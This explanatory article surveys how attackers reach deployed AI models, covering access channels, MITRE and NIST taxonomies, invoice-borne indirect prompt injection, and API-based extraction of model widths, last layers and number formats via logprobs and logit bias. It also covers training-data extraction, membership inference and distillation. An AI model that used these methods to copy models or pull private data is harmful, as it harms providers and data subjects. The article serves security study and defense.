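# How attackers reach deployed AI models: through APIs, through products that contain AI, and through the host system

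## What counts as access to a deployed model

A deployed AI model is a trained model in everyday use. The best known are large language models, which produce text a small piece at a time. Few users have a copy of the model itself. Most organizations lack the hardware and engineers to run one, so companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the models on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Other firms build products on these models, and much of the public uses models only through such products.

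Anyone who wants to study a deployed model, copy it or make it misbehave needs an access channel, a route through which someone outside the operator's control can observe the model, send it input or alter it. They might open an account with the provider, use a product that contains the model, plant text where such a product will pick it up, or break into the machines that run it. What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on the channel. A thief with a copy of the model can run it a million times unobserved, while a stranger who can only email a document to a company that uses the model may get one try and never see the result.

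### One request, from question to answer

A fictional company's suppliers email their invoices to a shared mailbox. A software developer has built the company an assistant that reads the invoices and answers staff questions in a chat window. The assistant can also look up past payments in the company's accounts and draft new ones, which a person must approve. It runs on a commercial language model that the provider hosts and bills by use, not on one the developer trained. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a similar real product, which monitors an inbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches vendors and drafts purchase documents for a person to review.

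An employee now types, "How much do we owe the printers this month?" The application adds to this question to build the prompt, the complete text the model will work from. It includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which staff normally never see. It also searches the stored invoices for relevant ones and copies them in, a step engineers call retrieval. Finally, it adds the earlier turns of the conversation and a description of each tool the model may use.

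The whole package goes to the provider through an inference API, a programming interface through which a customer sends inputs to a hosted model and receives its outputs. The provider's gateway checks who is calling, enforces rate limits and content policies, and counts usage for the bill. Even the developer does not control the exact text that reaches the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that when OpenAI's own coding agent sends a request, OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items and supplies the content of one of them, the system message. (The label is confusing. The system prompt in the ordinary sense comes from the developer, and OpenAI's system message ranks above it.)

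Serving software then turns the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and a scheduler picks a machine to process them. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the work that follows into two phases. In prefill, the machine processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the rest one at a time, passing each new token back through the model to get the next, until it produces a special end token.

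A model uses its weights, the learned numbers that define it, to generate each token. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model offline, without the provider. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, and the software picks one. Some APIs return these probabilities with the text, usually for only the few most likely tokens. They give them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and a near-certain token has a logprob close to 0.

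To save work, the machine also keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. *Simple is Better* (2026) notes that this cache stays in memory after the answer is finished, and a later prompt with the same beginning can reuse it. The cache can remain even when requests are stateless. Bolin uses that term for his agent's requests because each one carries the whole conversation, so the provider need not store it. Customers share the machines, and one customer's traffic can change how long another waits for an answer.

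The model may return an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that specifies an action for the application to carry out, such as looking up what the company has already paid the printers. The application does the lookup, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it produces an ordinary message. The limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. The application shows the final message to the employee and leaves out most of what came before it.

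Some providers also let customers change a model's weights through fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model further on them and hosts the result. The customer can use the new model but doesn't receive a copy of it.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a deployed AI system into five layers: the supply and customization of the model, the software that runs it, the interface and its metering, the assembly of the context, and the output and what people or programs do with it. With a public API, the provider operates the model, the software that runs it and the interface, while the developer assembles the context. Other arrangements divide these roles differently. A bank may have the weights running in an environment it controls or audits, or a reseller may sit between developer and provider, in which case the customer cannot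 easily check which model is answering. The host system is the hardware and software on which the weights are stored and run, whether that is a data-center cluster or a phone.

### MITRE's definition and its four techniques

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's aim at each stage, and technique, the means of achieving it. In the July 2026 release of *ATLAS*, the tactic AI Model Access covers an adversary "attempting to gain some level of access to an AI model". MITRE (2026) now releases ATLAS monthly, so entries may change.

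The definition gives three uses for access: gaining information, developing attacks, and supplying input to the model. The entry on inference APIs gives examples of each. An attacker can query a model to find out what kinds of output it can give or which family of models it belongs to. They can also build a misleading input and confirm that it works on the model before using it in a real attack. Or the query can itself be the attack, as when someone submits a malicious file that an AI malware scanner then classifies as clean.

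Four techniques belong to the tactic:

- AI Model Inference API Access is legitimate use of the programming interface. The attacker is simply a customer.
- AI-Enabled Product or Service means using a product with a model inside it. Logs or metadata may then give away details of the model or its outputs.
- Physical Environment Access means tampering with the place where a system collects its data, such as the scene in front of a camera.
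- Full AI Model Access means complete knowledge of the architecture and parameters. An attacker may take a copy away and work on it offline, where the owner can hardly detect anything.

MITRE grades the API and product techniques "realized", meaning that attackers have used them in real incidents, and the other two "demonstrated", one grade lower. It also treats model access as a separate tactic from Initial Access, which concerns a foothold in the surrounding system. The separation makes sense because a paying API customer can query a model without such a foothold.

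However, a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice is giving input to the assistant's model, which is one of MITRE's three uses of model access, yet MITRE classifies this attack (indirect prompt injection) under Execution, the tactic for getting malicious code to run. Someone who only measures how long another customer's answers take does not obviously fit any of the four techniques. MITRE's classification suits a catalogue that follows an intrusion from stage to stage, but it is too narrow for deciding who can reach a model. The broader notion of an access channel covers both cases.

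### Access and knowledge

Two attackers with the same access may know very different amounts about their target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the two apart in its vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy, list four capabilities that an attacker of a generative model may have:

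- Training data control is the power to insert or change some of the examples from which the model learns.
- Query access is the power to send the model inputs. It comes in degrees. Some interfaces let the user adjust how randomly the model picks its tokens, or push particular tokens up or down, and some return logprobs or several alternative answers.
- Resource control is the power to change documents or web pages that the model will take in while running.
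- Model control is the power to change the parameters, for instance through a fine-tuning API or because the weights are public.

How an intruder might break into the platform that runs the model, the taxonomy leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, and a black-box attack assumes little or none. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how well a system withstands the worst case.

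An attacker can know a lot about a model without having much access to the product that uses it. Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant had chosen an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A dishonest supplier could download the same model, inspect its weights and test invoices on it as much as they liked. They would then have white-box knowledge, or nearly so, since the strictest definition also requires the training data. But their access to the assistant would be the same as before. They could email it a PDF and would get no answer back. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also treats the attacker's position and knowledge as separate axes. Its example of an outsider with white-box knowledge is GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal gradients to search for text that will steer its output.

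Someone can also have a lot of access to a model while knowing very little about it. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a commercial model changes its weights without seeing them.

Sources do not always separate access to a model from knowledge about it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" to describe what outside testers, not attackers, can do. Black-box access means sending queries and seeing outputs, while white-box access includes seeing the model's internal computations and being able to fine-tune it. They treat information about the model, such as its training data, as a separate dimension. They class logprobs as gray-box access, whereas NIST counts them as a richer form of query access. MITRE's fourth technique combines access and knowledge by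 defining a form of access by what the attacker knows. It is safest to say "white-box access" only when someone can see the weights and computations of the target itself, and "white-box knowledge" when they have learned the same facts from any source. An operator can restrict a channel of access but cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

### Five properties of a channel

To compare channels, it helps to ask the same things of each: what the attacker can observe, what they can control, what a query costs, whether anyone can identify them, and whose authority their input carries. Observation and control fit into one line:

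o = g(f(x, c))

Here f is the model, x is the attacker's input, c is the context that others supply, g is whatever the interface hides or adds, and o is what the attacker sees. The model usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same x and c can produce different outputs.

The attacker's input, x, depends on who is attacking. For a curious employee, x is the question typed into the chat window, and c holds the system prompt and the retrieved invoices. For a supplier, x is the text of an invoice, and c includes the employee's question. In Microsoft's product, the supplier has to send that invoice as a PDF, because the agent processes no other email. An unrelated customer of the same provider writes nearly the whole prompt, leaving almost nothing in c. That customer has no access to the company's invoices but can study the same model, f, and MITRE warns that a weakness found this way may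 carry over to every application built on it. Fine-tuning and break-ins can replace f itself.

The interface's contribution, g, can help or hinder the attacker. A chat product may discard everything except the final text, but g also adds things that nobody meant as output, such as the time an answer takes. If c is hidden and changes, an attacker who sees a different answer cannot tell whether their new x or somebody else's new c caused it.

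The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how much of the model's output g discards. Suppose an attacker wants to know the probability p of one next token, and the true value is 0.5. With logprobs, a single query can be enough. With text alone, the attacker has to repeat the query and count how often the token appears. The standard error after n queries is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing it to 0.01 takes 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500 queries.

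Each query to a provider's service costs money, takes time and risks detection. The provider sees all the traffic and can respond with well-tested tools. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists rate limits, content filters, blocks on particular devices or internet addresses, and throttling of users who send requests too fast. These measures don't affect a person who runs a copy of the model at home, and they do little against someone who prepares the attack elsewhere and needs the live service only for a final check.

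Identifying an attacker depends partly on whether they have an account. API customers have accounts with payment details, and employees have logins, though thieves can steal either. The supplier may have neither. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that a person who controls content the agent will read may not be a user of the system, in which case there is no account to suspend. The company deploying the agent has some control over whether outsiders can reach it directly. Microsoft lets its customers decide whether vendors should email the mailbox the agent monitors, and notes that otherwise employees see each invoice first and have a chance to spot fraud.

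Authority is the least familiar property. Developers of language models train them to give some instructions more weight than others. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and assigns an authority level to each instruction, whether it comes from the company, a developer or a user. Under such a ranking, a supplier's invoice should carry no authority, because it is only material to read. But a ranking that a model has learned is weaker than one that software enforces. Zhou and colleagues, who sort attackers into six classes by the boundaries they cross, find that the authority boundary has no enforcement point in current models. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes commands that someone has typed into a field meant for data. When the invoice enters the prompt, it becomes part of the same sequence of tokens as the developer's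 instructions, and only the model's training separates the two.

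## What an API's answers reveal about the model and its training data

An inference API returns answers calculated with weights that the provider keeps secret. Customers can sometimes work out the weights from the answers. With a small model, a few dozen answers may be enough to recover every weight exactly. With a large language model, researchers have recovered only the last layer and some facts about the design, though the model may also repeat passages of its training data. How much a customer can learn depends largely on what the interface hides or adds.

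### Solving for the weights of a small model

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examines services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML that trained models for customers and answered queries to those models. The services returned a confidence value with each prediction, which made exact model extraction possible.

The simplest target is logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a "yes" from d input numbers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Undoing the squeeze gives

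log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and can compute the left side from the answer, which leaves d weights and one constant unknown. Each query supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough if no input is redundant given the others.

Suppose a payments company sells a fraud score for invoices. Its model has two inputs, the amount in units of $10,000 (x₁) and the number of years the vendor has been on file (x₂). The attacker sends three made-up invoices:

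| x₁ | x₂ | Returned p | log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1192 | −2 |

With both inputs at zero, only the constant remains, so b = −1. Raising x₁ to 1 adds w₁, so w₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and in the same way w₂ = −2 − (−1) = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can run it for free or work out which invoices will avoid being flagged. If the company flags every invoice with p above 0.5, an invoice passes when 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is below zero, so a vendor with two years on file can bill just under $15,000.

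Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets, and the copies matched the originals on every test input. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Against Amazon's live service, extracting a model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts. The number of queries does not depend on how much data went into training, so stealing a model can cost far less than building it.

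Other models take more work to copy. A neural network gives nonlinear equations, so the attacker has to start with a guess at the parameters and improve it step by step. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. A decision tree sorts inputs into branches, and each final branch has its own confidence value. An attacker can use that value to identify the branch, then change one feature of the input at a time to find where the branch changes. Copying two trees hosted on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

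The obvious defense against copying a model is to return predictions without confidence values. The attacker then has to search for the points where the answer changes from "yes" to "no". For several types of model, Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### The last layer of a language model

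A large language model has billions of weights in many nonlinear layers, and nobody knows how to solve for them all. But the final layer is linear. By then the model has condensed the prompt into a vector v of h numbers, where h is the model's width, or hidden dimension. It multiplies v by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, to get V scores called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

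V is much larger than h (32,000 tokens versus a width of 4,096 in one of the Llama models), so the logits cannot vary freely. Two papers from 2024 independently showed that an API customer can exploit this constraint: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta).

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Two prompts that produce the internal vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) give the logits

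(1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5)

Another prompt, with the internal vector (−1, 3), gives (−1, 3, 2, −5), which is twice the first answer minus the second. Every later answer will also be a combination of those two. An attacker can therefore find the model's width without seeing W or the internal vectors, by collecting answers until a new one is a combination of earlier ones. The width is the number of independent answers, called the rank of the collection.

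The answers also reveal the last layer, W, multiplied by a matrix the attacker doesn't know. Placed side by side as columns, the two answers equal WG, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). More queries will not let the attacker determine W itself, because a model with last layer WG and internal vectors G⁻¹v would give the same answers as the original.

Real answers contain rounding errors, so a new answer is never an exact mixture of the old ones. Both groups therefore compute the singular values of the collection, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values drop to almost zero. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, and their estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of them. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768 and traced the difference to the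 model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Recovering hidden scores with logit bias

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. Customers typically got logprobs for the five most likely tokens. But many APIs also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to ban unwanted words or steer the output. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens.

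Suppose the likeliest next token is R and the attacker wants the score of an unlikely token i. They add a bias of B = 20 to i, which lifts it into the top five, and the API returns logprobs for both tokens, yᵢ and y_R. Each logprob is a biased logit minus the same normalizing term, so subtracting one from the other removes that term:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If the API returns about 0 for i and −15 for R, subtracting the bias of 20 gives a true gap of 0 + 15 − 20 = −5, so token i's original logit is five below R's. The attacker can't recover the absolute logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the gaps are enough for the attack.

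Each query handles four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finlayson and colleagues found that anyone who has already collected enough full answers needs fewer queries. In the toy model, the first two entries of a new answer determine the other two. In a model with a width of 4,096, about 4,096 entries determine the remaining 96,000 or so, so each new prompt takes roughly 800 queries.

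Carlini and colleagues also attacked APIs that return less information. If the API returns only the top token's logprob, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1 and use the increase in the top token's probability to calculate the lowered token's probability. If the API returns no logprobs, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. Their best method without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five logprobs.

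With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

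The estimates are for layers that the researchers chose not to extract. For ada and babbage, they extracted the whole layer and compared it with the true weights, after allowing for the unknown G. The typical errors were 0.0005 and 0.0007, respectively. For comparison, random weights had an error of about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

OpenAI had asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. Meanwhile, Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, based on nearly 6,000 answers. This estimate is partly a guess. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the team chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the apparent rank.

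A model's width gives a rough idea of its size, but knowing the width and the last layer isn't enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear. They considered the result important mainly because nobody had previously extracted precise parameters from a deployed model of this kind.

### What providers changed, and what APIs return now

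OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that providers remove logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens. They also suggested that providers could forbid using logit bias and logprobs in the same request, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. Providers can also add noise to the logits, though this lowers quality somewhat, or pad the last layer with fake dimensions, which made the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt is less promising, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and the provider would have to pool records of everyone's prompts to notice.

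Recent papers differ on how much probability information commercial APIs return. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, list GPT-5 and Claude as returning no probabilities, Azure's OpenAI service as returning the top five, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning the top 20. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, say the usual commercial API returns a logprob only for the token the model produced and offers no logit bias. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, say that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose logprobs, although they obtained 20 at a time from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. The papers probably disagree partly because providers still sell older models with their older interfaces. The trend is clearly toward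 returning less, but the amount returned depends on the model as well as the company.

### What the remaining numbers give away

Zhang and colleagues used those 20 logprobs to find out how precisely a model stores its logits. The 32-bit format FP32 has very small steps between neighboring values, while the 16-bit format BF16 has larger steps and only 65,536 possible values. Providers use less precise formats to save money and rarely disclose which format they use.

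Suppose a format allowed only multiples of 0.25, and the logits of a three-token model were 2.25, 1.50 and 0.25. The logprobs would be about −0.475, −1.225 and −2.475, which look like arbitrary decimals. But each is a logit minus the same number, about 2.725, and adding that number back returns all three to the grid of allowed values. The attacker does not know the number, but can try each value the format allows for the first logit, work out the shift it implies, and check whether the same shift puts the other logprobs on the grid too. For BF16 that means at most 65,536 candidates, which takes milliseconds. Twenty logprobs are very unlikely to all fit a much coarser grid by chance.

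The test indicates that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Zhang and colleagues could not check these results with the providers. The test does not measure precision elsewhere in the model, and any high-precision arithmetic just before the softmax would make a low-precision model appear to be a high-precision one. Adding a little random noise to the logprobs defeats the test. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor.

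Rounding can also expose the absolute values of a model's logits, which probabilities hide completely because softmax cancels any shift common to all logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers these values from an interface that offers logit bias but no logprobs. The attack works because the steps between neighboring floating-point numbers double in size at every power of two. For example, a pair of tokens with logits 30 and 28 has the same probabilities as a pair with logits 29.875 and 27.875. In each pair, the attacker adds 2 to the higher logit and 4 plus about 0.0000014 to the lower. In the first pair, both sums come to 32, where the steps are too coarse to record the extra 0.0000014, so the tokens tie. In the second, the sums land at about 31.875, where the steps are fine enough to record it, so the token with the lower original logit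 wins and the attacker sees a different word.

If the range of the logits is known, the method recovers a pair exactly in at most 52 queries. It succeeded on all 128 test inputs with each of three popular serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. However, the tests ran locally on a small open model, and the method assumes that the same prompt always yields the same logits, which may not be true on shared hardware. The fix is to subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. Since the big providers have largely withdrawn logit bias, the finding matters most to organizations that use such software to host models themselves.

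Ellis and colleagues asked what is possible with a single logprob per generated token and no logit bias. Their attack, NightVision, feeds the model strange sequences of symbols that leave it very unsure what comes next. Sampling each prompt many times then turns up a large set of tokens that appear as answers to all of them. The logprobs of those tokens form a table, and its rank again points to the width. Over 32 open models the estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. (Response times gave rough estimates of depth and total size as well.)

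For models with billions of parameters, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost over $200,000 and yield only an approximate width, whereas Carlini and colleagues had paid $200 for an exact one. The restrictions did not close the leak, but they made it much more expensive to exploit.

### Theorems about partial answers

These attacks show what particular methods can do. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the limits that apply to any method when an API shows only the K highest-scoring of V tokens.

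They assume that the API returns the top K logits up to an unknown common shift. Let Z be the sum of e^z over the visible tokens and τ the lowest visible logit. No hidden token can score above τ, so the V − K hidden tokens together add somewhere between nothing and (V − K)e^τ to the total. Many different probability distributions fit the same answer. The theorem states that the largest distance between any two of them is exactly

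U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. If there are five tokens and the two visible ones have e^z values of 8 and 1, then Z is 9 and the three hidden tokens can add at most 3, so U = 3/(9 + 3) = 0.25.

Ordinary logprobs narrow this range because they include the normalizing term. If the API reports probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for the two visible tokens, the attacker knows that the hidden tokens share exactly 0.1, and the maximum distance falls from 0.25 to 0.1. On a small Qwen3 model trained for mathematics, with the top 20 tokens visible, U averaged 0.908 but the hidden probability averaged only 0.176. The 0.908 figure describes an interface that reveals less than the logprob APIs attackers have actually used, so it overstates how well truncation protects those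 APIs.

Nie and colleagues also bound the error of the best possible guess at the full distribution. They measure error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. When U is small, the worst-case error is about U/e. At the values of U they measured, they can prove only a lower bound on that error. Both results concern one answer at one position in the text. An attacker with outside knowledge can narrow the range. For example, the attacker may have the open model that the target's developer fine-tuned, and can then assume that fine-tuning changed the model's hidden scores only slightly. In the experiments, that assumption did not hold after heavy fine-tuning.

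According to Nie and colleagues, however, Golowich and colleagues showed in 2025 that the logprobs of language models form a matrix of approximately low rank, and proved that a learner can recover any model with low logit rank in polynomial time. This result covers the model's whole behavior, whereas the attacks of 2024 recovered only its last layer. But the learner must be able to request the full list of next-token probabilities for any text, which commercial APIs do not provide. Polynomial time also limits only how fast the running time grows with the size of the problem, so the running time could still be enormous.

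Even if an API perfectly limited logprobs, attackers could still train a copy of the model on the text the API returns. Nie and colleagues trained copies of their mathematics model and measured how much of its added skill each acquired. Training on the top-K scores transferred 12% of that skill, training on full logits transferred 56%, and training on the model's written solutions, a form of distillation, transferred 96%.

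### Training text that comes back out

A few models include training data in their parameters. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one such type, a classifier that stores some of its training examples and compares new inputs with them. When they solved for the parameters, they also recovered the stored examples, which in their test were recognizable images of handwritten digits.

Language models memorize some passages from their training data well enough to repeat them. Researchers usually test this by giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. The common version of the test always takes the most likely next token, so it gives a single yes-or-no result for each passage.

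*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the probability of the continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation. The common test would have missed this because the model's single likeliest continuation differed slightly from the book. Counting two near-identical versions as well raised the chance to at least 35.8%. In a sample of Wikipedia text, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model could reproduce 1.42% of passages exactly, and 2.57% when near-copies were included.

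These measurements were made on open-weight models by people who had the weights and knew the training text. An API customer has to sample outputs and recognize a training passage when it appears. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, the customer needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Restricting logprobs makes the search less efficient but does not stop it, since the passage appears in the output text itself.

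Liu and colleagues propose measuring the risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. An API meets their standard, (l, b)-inextractability, if any attacker needs on average at least 2ᵇ queries to obtain any protected run of l tokens. With b = 20, that is about a million queries.

### Guessing what was in the training set

Membership inference is a narrower attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The attack relies on a model's tendency to be more confident about examples it trained on. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that a particular person's record was in the training set reveals that person's diagnosis.

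Membership inference often works badly against the pretraining data of large language models. Liu and colleagues point to studies in which models gave such weak membership signals that an attacker would do little better than guess at random, even though the same models repeated training text. Membership is also hard to define for such data, because a sentence that the developer left out may still appear on another page that was included.

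Liu and colleagues prove that training data can be extractable even when the membership signal is weak. Membership inference depends on how much training on a passage raised its probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. Suppose a model that never trained on a particular copy of a famous sentence has a 50% chance of producing it, and a model that did has a 60% chance. The ratio is only 1.2, so membership is hard to detect, but the second model produces the sentence more often than not. Now suppose training raises the probability of a random-looking string from one in a billion to one in a million. That thousandfold increase is a strong membership signal, but the model will almost never produce the string. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, bounds the ratio but does not usefully limit the probability itself.

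Membership inference can work well against smaller classifiers, and it is easier when the service explains its predictions. Some services return a reason with each prediction, and the law sometimes requires one, for instance when a US lender refuses credit. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses such explanations to measure how far a record lies from the model's decision boundary, the line where the prediction would flip. Training records often lie farther from this boundary than other records do. Earlier attackers who saw only the predicted label had to estimate the distance by repeatedly making small changes to the input.

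LIME, a common explanation method, fits a simple linear rule to the model's behavior around the input. That rule's boundary is easy to compute, so a single response is enough to estimate the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation returns a slightly changed input that would have received a different prediction, such as the same loan application with a higher income. The size of the change gives another estimate of the distance.

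XposedMIA needs one query for each record it tests, and its success rate reached 0.95 on the most favorable of its six datasets and settings. However, it must first be calibrated on about 30 to 100 similar records that the attacker already knows were or were not in the training data, and many attackers will lack such records. Explanations can also help attackers extract a model. Earlier researchers rebuilt models from explanations that report how strongly each input affects the output, and trained copies of models on counterfactual explanations.

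### The dispute over restricting outputs

Providers have good reason to return less information. In 2016, removing confidence values made extracting a model up to 100 times more expensive. Removing logit bias raised the cost of learning a language model's width from hundreds of dollars to more than most attackers would pay. However, honest customers also used both features.

Customers can use an API's answers to detect when a provider has changed the model without telling them. A firm that tested its invoice assistant in March may be using a different model in June. Finlayson and colleagues show that the set of possible answers, the plane in the toy example, works as a signature of the model's last layer. If the answers change but stay in the same plane, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the plane moves, the last layer has changed. The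 same check can expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own, though a slight alteration to the model would defeat it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that compares a model's logprobs over time and needs no such reconstruction. Logprobs vary a little between requests even when the model hasn't changed, but the test could still detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of other audits. The precision test of Zhang and colleagues could likewise catch a provider that switches to a cheaper number format. Without logprobs, customers have to judge from the text alone, and standards and regulations give them little help. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of these and found that none addresses, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the model it promised.

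Outside safety evaluators have a similar complaint. Charnock and colleagues argue that logprobs make estimates of a model's dangerous capabilities less noisy, and that evaluators with shallow access can miss such capabilities. They acknowledge that an evaluator with logprobs could work out a model's width. They propose giving approved evaluators more access than the public and controlling the risk with confidentiality agreements, activity logs and accounts that expire. That is reasonable for a handful of evaluators, but it doesn't help ordinary customers who suspect that a provider has changed a model without telling them.

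Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers should regard the leak as a feature. They argue that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model, while the ability to check for changes builds trust. The stolen information does have little known use, and Carlini and colleagues, who worry more about what might follow, also saw no immediate practical consequences. But the argument is weaker for logit bias than for logprobs, because most of the cheap attacks on language models relied on logit bias, while Chauvin and colleagues' test for model changes needs only logprobs. A provider that returned logprobs without logit bias would still leak its number format and would lose the signature check, which needs full answers, but its customers could tell when the model had changed.

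## Copying a model's abilities through its API

A company can try to match a rival's model without having its weights, by sending the model questions, saving the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. How much the copying helped is still in dispute.

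### What the student learns from

Distillation originally used the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text the student predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to token i and pᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher would continue "The invoice has been" with "paid" (0.7), "approved" (0.2) or "rejected" (0.1), while the student gives these words 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89.

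An API that returns only text shows one of the three words. The student trains on that word, with a loss of −log p, which is 0.69 for "paid", 1.20 for "approved" and 1.61 for "rejected". Weighted by how often the teacher produces each word, these losses also average 0.89. Training on text therefore moves the student toward the same probabilities, but it takes more answers because each one is a single random draw.

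Quanta Magazine points out that the original method needs access to the teacher's internals, so an outsider cannot secretly use it on a closed model, though a student can still learn a lot from the teacher's answers to questions. Some researchers call this text-only version "imitation" and keep the word "distillation" for the original. The accusations of 2026 concern the text-only version, which can work very well. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, the student learned more of the teacher's mathematical skill from its written solutions than from its full logits.

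A copier usually starts with a capable base model (the student), either its own or an open-weight one. It assembles questions, often ones with known answers, and sends them to the model it wants to copy (the teacher). It discards the wrong answers, asks again if needed, and fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers. The teacher can also write new tasks or grade the student's attempts. Both help with reinforcement learning, in which the student generates many answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

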